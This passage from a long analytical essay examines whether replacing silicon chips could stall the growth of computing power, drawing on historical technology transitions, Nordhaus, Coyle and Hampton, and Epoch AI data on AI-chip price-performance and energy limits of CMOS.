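where $P$ is the set of mental processes that intelligence requires and $b_p$ is the machine's performance on process $p$, from 0 to 1. Research raises $b_p$, but it also adds new processes to $P$, which Plebe and Perconti called "process spawning". Suppose scientists think vision consists of ten processes, and machines score 0.5 on each. The distance is 5. Raising every score to 0.8 should reduce it to 2, but if the same research uncovers five further processes on which machines score zero, the distance rises to 7.

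Plebe and Perconti's main example was vision. In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how cells in the brain's first visual area respond to what the eye sees, and researchers hoped that artificial vision would soon follow. But this area turned out to do only a small, simple part of the work of seeing. They saw the same pattern in language. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman built a neural network that learned some grammar from a vocabulary of a few words, and Plebe and Perconti wrote that no model in the following twenty years had achieved comparable results. That example is now outdated, since language models handle ordinary text.

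The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a reply in the same book. He argued that evolution took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, whereas it should have taken far longer if intelligence became ever harder to improve. He accused Plebe and Perconti of making up a plausible-sounding formula that ignored this record and the record of human technology. He thought that once AI systems designed their successors, only a sudden, extreme fall in returns just past the human level could prevent an intelligence explosion. His reply is effective against the idea that people must understand every part of a mind before they can build one, since evolution produced minds without any understanding. It doesn't show how long human researchers would need to build an AI that can design its successors. Yudkowsky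 remarked in passing that Moore's law had "already broken down", and evidently didn't think this ruled out an intelligence explosion.

Plebe and Perconti mentioned hardware mainly to say that it wouldn't help. They wrote that the fastest chips for simulating the brain's circuits would be useless if nobody knew what those circuits should compute. Their hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect a delay from changing chips. But process spawning may describe the development of a new chip technology better than it describes AI. Engineers who get a molecular switch to work then need wires of the same size, insulators between them, and a way to make billions of copies. A chip won't run until they have solved all of these problems, and they may discover some only after solving others.

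### Four sources of delay

**The successor technology may not be ready.** *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives an extreme example of a design that came before the technology needed to build it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get precise enough parts. Suitable technology didn't exist until about a century later, when other people had to rediscover his ideas.

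But a technology can mature in another market before computing needs it. Engineers had developed vacuum tubes for radio and radar before they used them for codebreaking in the Second World War. Such a market gives a new technology paying customers while the old one is still improving, but this helps only if those customers want the qualities that computers require. A material that works well in a radio with a few hundred transistors may be useless for a processor that needs billions of nearly identical ones.

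**The successor may start out worse or more expensive.** Silicon has had decades of refinement, and a new device has to compete with the latest chips. Sara Hooker, then at Google, describes how this discouraged alternatives while ordinary processors were improving quickly. She writes that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Suppose a company designs a specialized chip that would be four times as fast as today's ordinary processors, which double in speed every two years. After three years of development, ordinary processors are 2.8 times as fast as they were at the start, so the new chip is only 1.4 times as fast as they are, and a year later they catch up. Hooker reports that hardware pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so this chip would lose money.

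If silicon processors stopped improving, this obstacle would disappear. The same chip would remain four times as fast, so investors would have more reason to pay for it. The stall would not make the new technology any more mature, however.

**Programmers may have to rebuild their software and tools.** Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with many layers, by 1963, and then reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition, but most AI researchers took three decades to accept that such networks were promising.

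Hooker attributes the delay largely to CPUs. A CPU exchanges data with its memory through a narrow channel, which the matrix multiplications in a neural network quickly fill. Some companies built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited programs based on logical rules, then the dominant approach to AI. The field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited such programs too. Neural networks succeeded only after researchers started using GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

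Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Even if she is right about neural networks, keeping the old architecture caused the delay, and changing the hardware ended it. The chips were also silicon throughout. Her history shows how closely software depends on hardware, but it isn't an example of a new device causing a setback.

Because AI methods depend on hardware, a change of technology could cause a setback if the new machines don't suit the methods that developers now use. Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about transformers, the design behind most language models. Chipmakers optimize for transformers, so researchers may neglect alternatives that could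 be better in the long run, such as diffusion models for text. Replacing today's hardware might therefore hurt transformers and help the alternatives.

How much software people have to replace depends on which part of the technology changes. Chips built from a new switch that performs the same logic as a transistor could run existing programs, although engineers would need new tools to design them. A new architecture requires new programs as well. Researchers can start on these early. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also help create a market for it.

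**Companies have already invested money and skill in the old technology.** Suppose a chip costs $100 to make, of which $60 pays for the factory and $40 for materials and labour. A company that has already paid for its silicon factory can profitably sell chips at any price above $40. A newcomer with the same costs has to charge $100, so its chips must be 2.5 times as good to match the value of a $40 chip. Its engineers also lack decades of experience with the new materials. Similarly, according to Hooker, the neural-network chips of the 1990s failed because each new version required expensive custom silicon and no consumer market existed to pay for it.

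A niche market can pay for the first factories, as video game buyers paid for the development of GPUs. A successor may also be able to use existing silicon factories. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil pointed out that manufacturers were already stacking circuits in three dimensions in memory chips and image sensors. Stacking lets companies keep using much of their equipment and experience. A successor made from a very different material would be harder to start manufacturing.

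### A model of two technologies

Whether these problems cause a temporary setback or a lasting delay depends on a few numbers. Suppose the best silicon chips double in price-performance every two years and then stop improving. A successor is available at that moment, but it has one eighth of silicon's price-performance, which puts it three doublings behind ($2^3 = 8$). Buyers choose whichever technology has the better price-performance.

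If the successor also doubles every two years, it needs six years to reach silicon's level, and computing power does not grow during that time. Afterward it grows at its old rate but remains six years behind its earlier trend. A milestone that requires 1,024 times the computing power available when silicon stalled, which is ten doublings, therefore arrives after 26 years instead of 20.

If the successor doubles every year, it passes silicon after three years. Computing is then 2.8 times below the earlier trend, but the gap is closing. After six years the successor has doubled six times, from one eighth of silicon's final level to eight times that level. The earlier trend, with three doublings in six years, would have reached the same point. Only milestones due within those six years are therefore delayed. For example, a milestone due after two years arrives after four. Later milestones arrive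 early if the successor keeps up its pace.

If silicon's successor initially matches silicon's performance and then doubles it every two years, the trend continues unchanged. Kurzweil's theory depends on this kind of smooth transition.

The general result is short. If the successor starts $n$ doublings behind and doubles every $\tau$ years, computing stands still for $n\tau$ years. If the old doubling time was $T$ and the successor's is shorter, computing rejoins the earlier trend after

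$$t = \frac{n\tau T}{T-\tau}$$

years. The table applies this to several cases, all with an old doubling time of two years.

| Successor's starting level | Its doubling time | Standstill | Back on the earlier trend | Arrival of a milestone due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 years | 9 years | Never | 39 years |
| 1/8 | 2 years | 6 years | Never | 26 years |
| 1/8 | 18 months | 4.5 years | After 18 years | 19.5 years |
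| 1/8 | 1 year | 3 years | After 6 years | 13 years |
| 1/2 | 2 years | 2 years | Never | 22 years |
| Equal | 2 years | None | At once | 20 years |

The successor's starting level has to be measured by its performance per dollar on real work. A computer built from switches that are ten times as fast as transistors in the laboratory may still start far behind. If programs at first use only half of the new machine's speed, the successor starts one more doubling behind, which adds two years to the delay if it improves at silicon's old rate. If the successor isn't available when silicon stalls, every year of waiting adds a year to the standstill.

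Overlap between the technologies can shorten the standstill or remove it, but only if the successor gains on silicon during the overlap. Suppose the successor reaches one eighth of silicon's level six years before silicon stalls. If it doubles every year while silicon doubles every two, it catches up just as silicon stops, and computing never stands still. If both double every two years, the successor is still at one eighth when silicon stops, and computing stands still for six years while it catches up. A niche market must therefore let the successor improve faster than silicon, not merely survive. Silicon would probably flatten gradually rather than stop all at once, giving a steadily improving successor some time to close the gap.

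The successor's growth rate matters most in the long run, and it is the hardest of these facts to know in advance. Kurzweil expected each paradigm to be more powerful and efficient than the last, and the doubling times in his data did shorten over the twentieth century. But the faster the old technology was growing, the harder its trend is to rejoin. Kurzweil's later figures imply a doubling every 16 months. Against that trend, a successor that starts at one eighth of the trend's level and doubles every year needs twelve years to catch up instead of six, and one that doubles every 16 months stays four years behind.

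## Did earlier changes of technology interrupt the growth of computing?

Past changes of technology give some evidence of how far behind a successor starts and how quickly it catches up. None of the long-term studies of computing found that a change of device halted growth altogether, but their data are too coarse to show a pause of two or three years. Some kinds of computing did fall behind their earlier trend. The clearest case is single processors, whose speed began to grow more slowly around 2005 and has never returned to that trend.

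### Two centuries of machines

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives the longest record, covering 253 devices, from clerks adding by hand in 1850 to the desktop computers of 2006. Nordhaus counted a person calculating by hand as one unit of computing power and rated each machine on the tasks of its day, from addition for early calculators to test programs such as a chess player or a fluid simulation for modern computers. By 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit of computing power had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline since 1945.

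Nordhaus estimated a separate rate of decline in computing costs for each decade after 1945. His rates compound continuously, so costs falling at 45.1 percent a year halve in $\ln 2/0.451$, or about 1.5 years.

| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve | Technologies in Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | Vacuum tubes until 1961, transistors from 1956 |
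| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | Transistors, microprocessors from 1971 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | Transistors until 1979, microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | Microprocessors |

Growth barely changed when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. It slowed later, for a decade, while microprocessors (complete processors on one chip) were taking over. By 1985, computing cost about four times as much as it would have if the 1965–1975 trend had continued. Costs then fell so fast that they were back on that trend by about 1989, which is consistent with a temporary setback.

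It is hard to know whether the new technology caused the slowdown. Nordhaus could not explain it, and when he used a second method, it appeared earlier, in the 1960s and 1970s. It could also be partly an artefact of his sample. The median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of the median machine of the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had started to replace mainframes in his data.

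Averages over ten years can also hide a short pause. Suppose progress had stopped for two years between 1955 and 1965 and otherwise continued at the pace of the previous decade. The average rate would have fallen from 45 percent a year to 36. Nordhaus's estimate of how much growth changed in 1955 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so he couldn't have told this pause from ordinary scatter. Even a five-year pause would be within two standard errors of his result.

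The choice of test adds to the uncertainty. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 computers, which came out over eleven months in 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar rose by 24 percent a year on one set and 38 percent on the other.

The data from before 1945 are much worse. Estimates of the same early machine's speed differ by as much as a factor of three, equal to almost 40 years of progress at the prewar rate of about 3 percent a year. The relay computers in Nordhaus's data date only from 1939 to 1944, so progress in relay computers hardly had time to level off before tubes replaced relays. The early changes of technology in Kurzweil's series are therefore very weak evidence that successor technologies arrive on time.

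### Plotting only the best machines

In 2006, Koh and Magee published another long record, which tracks how well technology performs a function, such as calculating, regardless of the device. Its six series measure calculation speed, information storage and information transmission, each with and without taking cost into account. Koh and Magee assumed that each series had grown at a constant exponential rate.

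Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this assumption and rejected it for all six series. They fitted the curve

$$y(t) = \left[1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\right]^{1/\lambda}$$

where $y$ is performance, $t$ is time, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants that they estimated. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If $\lambda$ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, and performance eventually becomes infinite, which is physically impossible. In every series $\lambda$ was negative.

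Other accelerating curves fitted about as well. In five of the six series, two exponentials joined at a break scored slightly better than this curve, but the differences were too small for Nagy and colleagues to choose between the models. They also warned that the curves may not predict future growth.

Acceleration over more than a century is good evidence that changes of technology did not leave computing further and further behind. It is little evidence about short pauses, because Koh and Magee's series include only machines that set a new record. Suppose the best performance stays at 1 for five years, and then a new technology raises it to 32. The series would have only two points, and the line through them would show performance doubling every year. The underlying database also has gaps, so a few years without a new record could mean either no progress or no data. Nagy and colleagues'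 model allows errors to persist from one year to the next, so it would treat several years below the curve as noise.

It still makes sense to plot the best machines, because a new technology's poor early versions don't reduce what computing can do. People can keep using the old technology while the new one is worse. Nordhaus's data include ordinary machines, so they are better for judging what typical users had.

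A new technology can appear slower than the old one when expert users are compared, but faster when typical users are. Nordhaus describes a contest in Tokyo in 1946 between a champion abacus user and the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, and the calculator operator took 120. But abacus users with the lowest licence were only about 10 percent faster than people working by hand, whereas a calculator company had reported in 1909 that its machine made a clerk six times as fast.

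Long records show that fitting an S-curve to early data is an unreliable way to locate a limit. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, fitted one to the data behind Gordon Moore's original prediction and got a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008, the actual figure was about a billion. Magee also found that Moore's law had continued an existing trend, since calculation had already improved about ten-millionfold in the fifty years before Moore's prediction, mostly on other devices.

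### Vacuum tubes to transistors

Early transistors were expensive, and the experimental transistor computers of the early 1950s were generally slower than the best tube machines. This did little to slow the growth of computing because manufacturers kept building computers from tubes. The two technologies overlap by five years in Nordhaus's data, and by the end of the overlap transistor machines were clearly better. IBM's 7090, which reached its first customers in 1959, was a transistor version of the company's tube-based 709 and ran about six times as fast.

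The cost of computing fell quickly too. For the median machine in Nordhaus's data, the cost of a fixed amount of computing power was about 23 times lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s. (His table misprints the 1950s figure as a hundred times higher, but his growth rates use the right one.)

Computing did not stall during the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, because the two technologies overlapped. Transistors started out behind tubes, but they got cheaper and better while tubes were still in production. They also had buyers outside computing, such as makers of hearing aids and radios.

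The first microprocessors started much further behind existing supercomputers. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, gives the clock speed of Intel's first one, the 4004 of 1971, as 750 kHz. The CDC 6600, a 1965 supercomputer built from separate transistors, ran at 10 MHz, and the Cray-1 of 1975 reached 80 MHz. Microprocessor clock speeds rose by about 25 percent a year on average. At that rate, they would have taken about 12 years to match the CDC 6600 and 21 to match the Cray-1.

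Clock speed is only a rough guide to performance, but a gap that large reflects a real difference. The gap didn't delay progress in the fastest computers, because supercomputer makers kept using and improving other chips. Meanwhile, microprocessors were cheap enough for calculators and personal computers, a market that supercomputers didn't serve. A new technology can be far behind for two decades without causing a setback if the old one still has room to improve.

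### Bipolar chips to CMOS

Bipolar transistors and CMOS are both silicon technologies, so this change was less drastic than replacing silicon would be. The fastest bipolar circuits steered a constant current along one path or another, so they drew power even when they weren't switching. CMOS pairs two kinds of transistor, one of which blocks the current while the other conducts, so a CMOS circuit at the time used almost no power at rest. CMOS circuits were also easier to pack onto a chip in large numbers. Etiemble concludes that heat was the main reason the industry gave up bipolar chips.

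IBM switched its mainframes from bipolar to CMOS processors in the 1990s. Each processor in its first CMOS mainframes, in 1994, was much slower than those in its last bipolar ones. The CMOS processors matched the bipolar ones in the 1997 models and passed them in the 1998 models. In the meantime, IBM could link more processors together. A bank handling thousands of separate transactions could use the extra processors, but a customer with one long program that ran on a single processor lost speed or stayed on the old machine.

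The change set those customers back about four years. It hardly affected the rest of the industry, where personal computers and workstations already ran on CMOS. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing halved about every year throughout the 1990s.

Etiemble thinks a new technology usually needs to perform at least ten times better than the old one to replace it. IBM's case suggests that the advantage doesn't have to be in speed. IBM accepted slower processors for several years because CMOS was cooler and denser and could improve much further.

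### The end of Dennard scaling

When Dennard scaling failed around 2005, silicon CMOS lost one of its main ways of improving, and no other device was ready to take over. This is the closest that electronic computers have come to the situation Kaku feared.

According to Intel figures that Etiemble reproduces, clock speeds rose about 200-fold between 1986 and 2003, and performance on a standard test rose about 1,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. But between 2008 and 2022, clock speeds rose only from 3 GHz to between 5 and 6 GHz. If they had continued to rise by 25 percent a year, they would have reached almost 70 GHz. Etiemble says that the transistors of 2022 could have switched at tens of gigahertz, but the chips would have overheated.

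Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how this affected the cost of computing from 2000 to 2022. They used the standard SPEC tests, which measure how quickly a processor finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Having several cores (processors on the same chip) helps much more with the second measure. The tests also separate integer work, such as compiling a program, from floating-point work, such as simulating the weather. Coyle and Hampton matched the scores to chip prices and estimated how fast costs fell in three periods.

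They give their rates as changes in base-10 logarithms, which makes them look smaller than they are. A rate written as 25.4 percent a year means that costs fell by 44 percent a year and halved every 14 months. The table converts all their rates into halving times.

| Kind of work | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integer task on a CPU | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years (may be no fall at all) |
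| Many integer tasks on a CPU | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| One floating-point task on a CPU | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |
| Many floating-point tasks on a CPU | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| Floating-point arithmetic on a GPU | No data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of most kinds of CPU work fell much more slowly after 2005. This contradicts their abstract, which dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s. Growth in the total amount of work a processor could do, regardless of its price, did not slow until about 2015.

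These figures are better than Nordhaus's at showing a slowdown because they use 200 to 300 observations for each CPU test over about two decades. But Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the break points beforehand, so the dates are approximate. The last period also includes the pandemic chip shortages, which Coyle and Hampton suggest may have contributed to the rise in floating-point costs, along with demand for AI and scientific computing. The tests mostly involve servers, so the trend may differ for laptops and phones.

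Growth in energy efficiency slowed as well. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per joule of energy had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000. This cut the gain per decade from about 83-fold to about 14-fold. After twenty years at the slower rate, efficiency is about one thirty-third of what the old trend would have given.

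Koomey's earlier trend ran from tube computers to modern chips without an obvious break. A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for more than 98 percent of the variation in his data. Even with that fit, a typical machine could be two years ahead of the line or behind it if the machines were evenly spaced over fifty years, so the trend could hide a short pause.

Some manufacturers did better than the average after 2000. AMD made its mobile processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, doubling their efficiency every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the result and credited better design and a close focus on energy use.

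### What parallel chips recovered

Chip designers responded to the heat problem by using several small cores in place of one large one. This helps, Etiemble explains, because the power a core uses is roughly proportional to its area, but its speed rises only with the square root of its area. A core four times as large as a small one uses four times the power but is only twice as fast. Four small cores use the same power as the large one and can together do twice as much work.

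This helps only if the work can be divided. If every step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, the calculation runs on a single basic core, which is slower than the large core it replaced.

GPUs take the same approach much further. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of arithmetic on GPUs halved every 2.1 years until 2015 and every 3.7 years afterwards. Both rates are faster than those for CPUs in the same periods, but slower than the rate before 2005 for CPUs running many tasks at once.

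People who moved suitable work from CPUs to GPUs, as researchers did with the cat-recognition network, also got an immediate gain. These rates don't include that gain because each rate covers only one kind of chip. Users can make the switch only once, and after that they depend on how fast GPUs improve.

Graphics, neural networks and many scientific simulations could use GPUs well, but most everyday programs couldn't. The end of Dennard scaling was therefore a much smaller problem for AI than for ordinary software.

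### Products, tasks and computing as a whole

Individual technologies often stop improving for a while. In 2005 the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that progress came in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sudden jumps. Some competing technologies overtook each other more than once, and in other cases neither overtook the other. The study tested the usual theory that a new technology starts below the old one, improves along an S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead, and found that this doesn't always happen.

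One of their examples is lighting. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which got better every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved sharply and took the lead back. A forecaster who saw the stall would probably have concluded that gas discharge had reached its limit.

This is compatible with the smooth trends that Magee and Nagy and colleagues describe. If several technologies perform the same function and improve in jumps at different times, the best available performance can rise quite steadily even though each technology often stands still. But the trend stays smooth only while several alternatives can improve, and today nearly every chip is CMOS.

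For some kinds of work, a pause can become a lasting delay. The speed of programs that run one step at a time has fallen further behind its pre-2005 trend every year, and two decades later no successor technology has restored that trend.

It is harder to say how far computing as a whole has fallen behind. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, argues that no reliable general measure of progress exists, because computing systems differ so much in size and purpose. Coyle and Hampton tried to construct one by combining the costs of CPUs and GPUs, but they had to guess how much computing people did on each. The cost of computing fell about 30-fold between 2005 and 2022 if GPUs did about half of it by 2022, but only about 11-fold if they did 5 percent. At the pace of 2000–2005, it would have fallen about 2,100-fold.

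These gains are far smaller than the 11,200-fold improvement that Kurzweil reports for 2005–2023. Coyle and Hampton's rates for GPUs alone imply only about a 70-fold gain between 2006 and 2022. The most likely explanation is that Kurzweil plots the best hardware available at each date. His figure would then include the one-time gains from moving to AI accelerators and less precise numbers, whereas Coyle and Hampton measured GPUs at a fixed precision. If so, Kurzweil's claim that growth continued without a setback is roughly right for AI but badly wrong for most other software.

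Even for AI, the recovery after 2005 may be hard to repeat. Parallel chips improved largely because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on each chip, which designers used to add cores. If transistors stop shrinking, designers will have to find other ways to improve performance.

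## How much improvement is left in silicon chips?

Silicon chips are still improving, but more slowly than they did before 2005, and AI chips have recently gained more from new designs than from smaller transistors. Roughly another 200-fold gain in energy efficiency seems physically possible, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. Smaller transistors are moving chips toward that limit so slowly that silicon could stop driving growth long before chips reach it.

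### The forecasts of the end

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019. Kaku expected computers' progress to slow and perhaps stop between 2020 and 2025. Whether they were right depends on which trend is measured, because improvements in density, cost and speed slowed or stopped at different times.

Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly than before. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, reported that density now takes more than three years to double, up from two. Nvidia's AI chips show a similar pace. The P100, a GPU from 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon, and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on 814. Density therefore rose 3.9-fold in six years, doubling about every three years.

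Zhang proposed a new law in which the logarithm of density grows in proportion to $x/\ln x$, where $x$ is the number of years since 1943. This formula understates the slowdown. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.3 years in 2022, but Zhang reports three years.

The cost of making a transistor is harder to establish because manufacturers rarely publish their costs, but chip prices give a rough idea. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times as many as the P100, so the price per transistor fell by a factor of about 2.5 in nine years. Halving every two years would have cut it by a factor of 23. Chip prices also cover memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit, so the manufacturing cost per transistor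 may have fallen faster.

Increases in clock speed were the first to falter. They had provided about half of each generation's gain before 2000, according to Zhang's figures, but largely stopped around 2005, about fifteen years before the period Kaku named.

Both forecasts were therefore roughly right about the end of two-year doubling, but Kaku was wrong if he meant a complete stop. He had a good physical reason to worry about electrons leaking from tiny transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design could waste 520 watts through leakage, about three quarters of the H100's power budget. In the 2010s manufacturers greatly reduced leakage without abandoning silicon by switching to FinFETs, whose current flows through a raised fin with the controlling electrode on three sides.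 The same calculation for FinFETs gives about 0.01 watts.

### The next transistors

Names such as "3-nanometre process" make transistors sound smaller than they are. In such a process, neighbouring gates (the electrodes that turn transistors on and off) are about 48 nanometres apart. The 2022 edition of the IEEE's industry roadmap projected that this distance would fall to 38 nanometres by 2037. Shrinking transistors by the same proportion in both length and width would raise their density just 1.6-fold in fifteen years.

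Manufacturers are therefore also changing how they build and connect transistors. The table lists four changes and the dates that companies and research institutes had given for them by the end of 2025.

| Change | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | The gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage and allows a lower voltage | Samsung from 2022, Intel and TSMC from 2025 |
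| Power delivery from the back | Power wires move beneath the transistors, which leaves more room for signal wires above and wastes less voltage | Intel from 2025, TSMC planned for late 2026 |
| High-NA lithography | Wider optics print finer patterns | Intel planned for about 2027 |
| Stacked transistors | The two kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit sit one above the other, which saves area | Early 2030s |

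Of these changes, only High-NA lithography prints smaller features. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is about

$$k_1\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $\mathrm{NA}$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k_1$ depends on the process. The newer machines use the same 13.5-nanometre light as their predecessors but raise $\mathrm{NA}$ from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature from about 13 nanometres to 8. The improvement is real, but a manufacturer can also print a fine pattern in several passes on an older machine. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, said it would introduce its A14 process in 2028 without High-NA.

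TSMC's targets for its A14 process show how slow progress has become. The company promised a little over 20 percent more logic density than its N2 process, which it brought into production in late 2025, and up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. If density rises 20 percent every three years, it takes about eleven years to double. The cut in power raises energy efficiency by a factor of at most 1.43, or about 13 percent a year.

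Stacking transistors could bring a larger jump in density, and it shortens some wires, which saves energy. But the gain from going from one layer to two is available only once, and each further layer makes the chip harder to build and cool.

### What AI buyers have gained

AI chips have improved much faster than these transistor figures suggest. Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of the accelerators companies bought each quarter rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives 49 percent. Kurzweil's 2024 figures imply a somewhat faster doubling, every 16 months.

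The growth behind the 49 percent average was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Three years of data cover little more than one such change of generation. Over a longer period of nine years, the rate was also about 49 percent a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100.

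Most of that gain came early, as the figures for individual Nvidia chips show. The P100's value in the table follows from the 37-fold comparison, and the others come from Epoch AI, all relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Year | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |

Between the P100 and the A100, price-performance rose about tenfold in four years, or 79 percent a year. From the A100 to the GB300 it rose 3.6-fold in five years, or 29 percent a year.

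Figures based on Nvidia's prices also understate what silicon can do. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the same scale, 2.5 times the GB300's score. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google, because it uses what Google pays to have TPUs made but what customers pay for Nvidia's chips. Competition could make Nvidia's chips cheaper without technical progress, but only until Nvidia's profit margin is gone.

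### Smaller transistors or shorter numbers?

The GB300 performs about 200 times as well as the P100. It has 13.6 times as many transistors, partly because it uses a larger area of silicon, so everything else contributed another factor of about 15. Much of that factor of 15 came from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy and area to fetch and interpret instructions, and tensor cores reduce this overhead by doing many calculations per instruction.

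Chips also got faster by using shorter numbers. A multiplier for four-bit numbers is much smaller than one for sixteen-bit numbers, so more fit on a chip. Neural networks can tolerate the lost accuracy because their answers depend on many small contributions, whose rounding errors partly cancel.

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, held the number format fixed to exclude gains from changing it. Sixteen-bit performance per chip rose by 36 percent a year and 32-bit performance at a similar rate, while tensor cores and special formats brought further gains. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it gave a lower figure for raw operations per second, about 20 percent a year, and 30 percent a year for the cost-effectiveness of leading chips. Both growth rates for raw speed include the effects of larger chips and changed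 layouts as well as smaller transistors.

The 49 percent growth rate excludes simple gains from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

This correction is imperfect because the GB300's higher score comes entirely from four-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 does 1.5 times as many four-bit operations per second as the GB200 but no more eight-bit ones. If buyers used only eight-bit numbers, the GB300 would score about 1.55, less than the GB200, and the gain since the A100 would shrink from 3.6-fold to 2.4-fold (19 percent a year).

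Shrinking transistors contributed even less to the recent gains than these figures suggest. Nvidia used two versions of the same TSMC process for the H100 and the Blackwell chips, so Blackwell's advantage came mostly from more silicon in each package, better circuits and lower-precision numbers.

The last of these methods will soon run out. Designers have cut the bits used per number from 32 to 16, 8 and 4, and each halving has roughly doubled the number of operations per second. Two more halvings would reach one bit, which can represent only two values. At the usual rate, they would give at most another fourfold gain, even if AI models could tolerate such crude arithmetic.

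Energy efficiency has grown almost as fast as price-performance. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading accelerators doubled every two years. Its later page *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 percent a year. If smaller and better transistors now contribute about 13 percent a year, as TSMC's targets suggest, chip design has to add about 24 percent a year to maintain that pace ($1.13 \times 1.24 \approx 1.4$).

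### The energy limit of CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could become if engineers optimized them for energy as far as physics and practical design allow. Two costs dominate the energy that a chip uses for an operation. It has to switch transistors, and it has to charge the wires between them:

$$E = Q_SN_T + C_LLNV^2$$

In the first term, $Q_S$ is the energy lost each time a transistor switches and $N_T$ is the number of times transistors switch in one operation. In the second term, $C_L$ is the capacitance of a metre of wire, $L$ is the average wire length, $N$ is the number of wires charged, and $V$ is the voltage.

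The estimate for switching starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Random thermal motion would cause constant errors in a transistor that used so little energy, so Ho and colleagues allowed at least ten times as much.

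Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from the design of a four-bit multiplier. It needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time. They used a wide range for this estimate because real chips also need circuits to control the multipliers. With this overhead, they estimated, an H100 needs about ten times as many transistors as its multipliers alone.

| Quantity | Present value | Range at the limit |
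|---|---|---|
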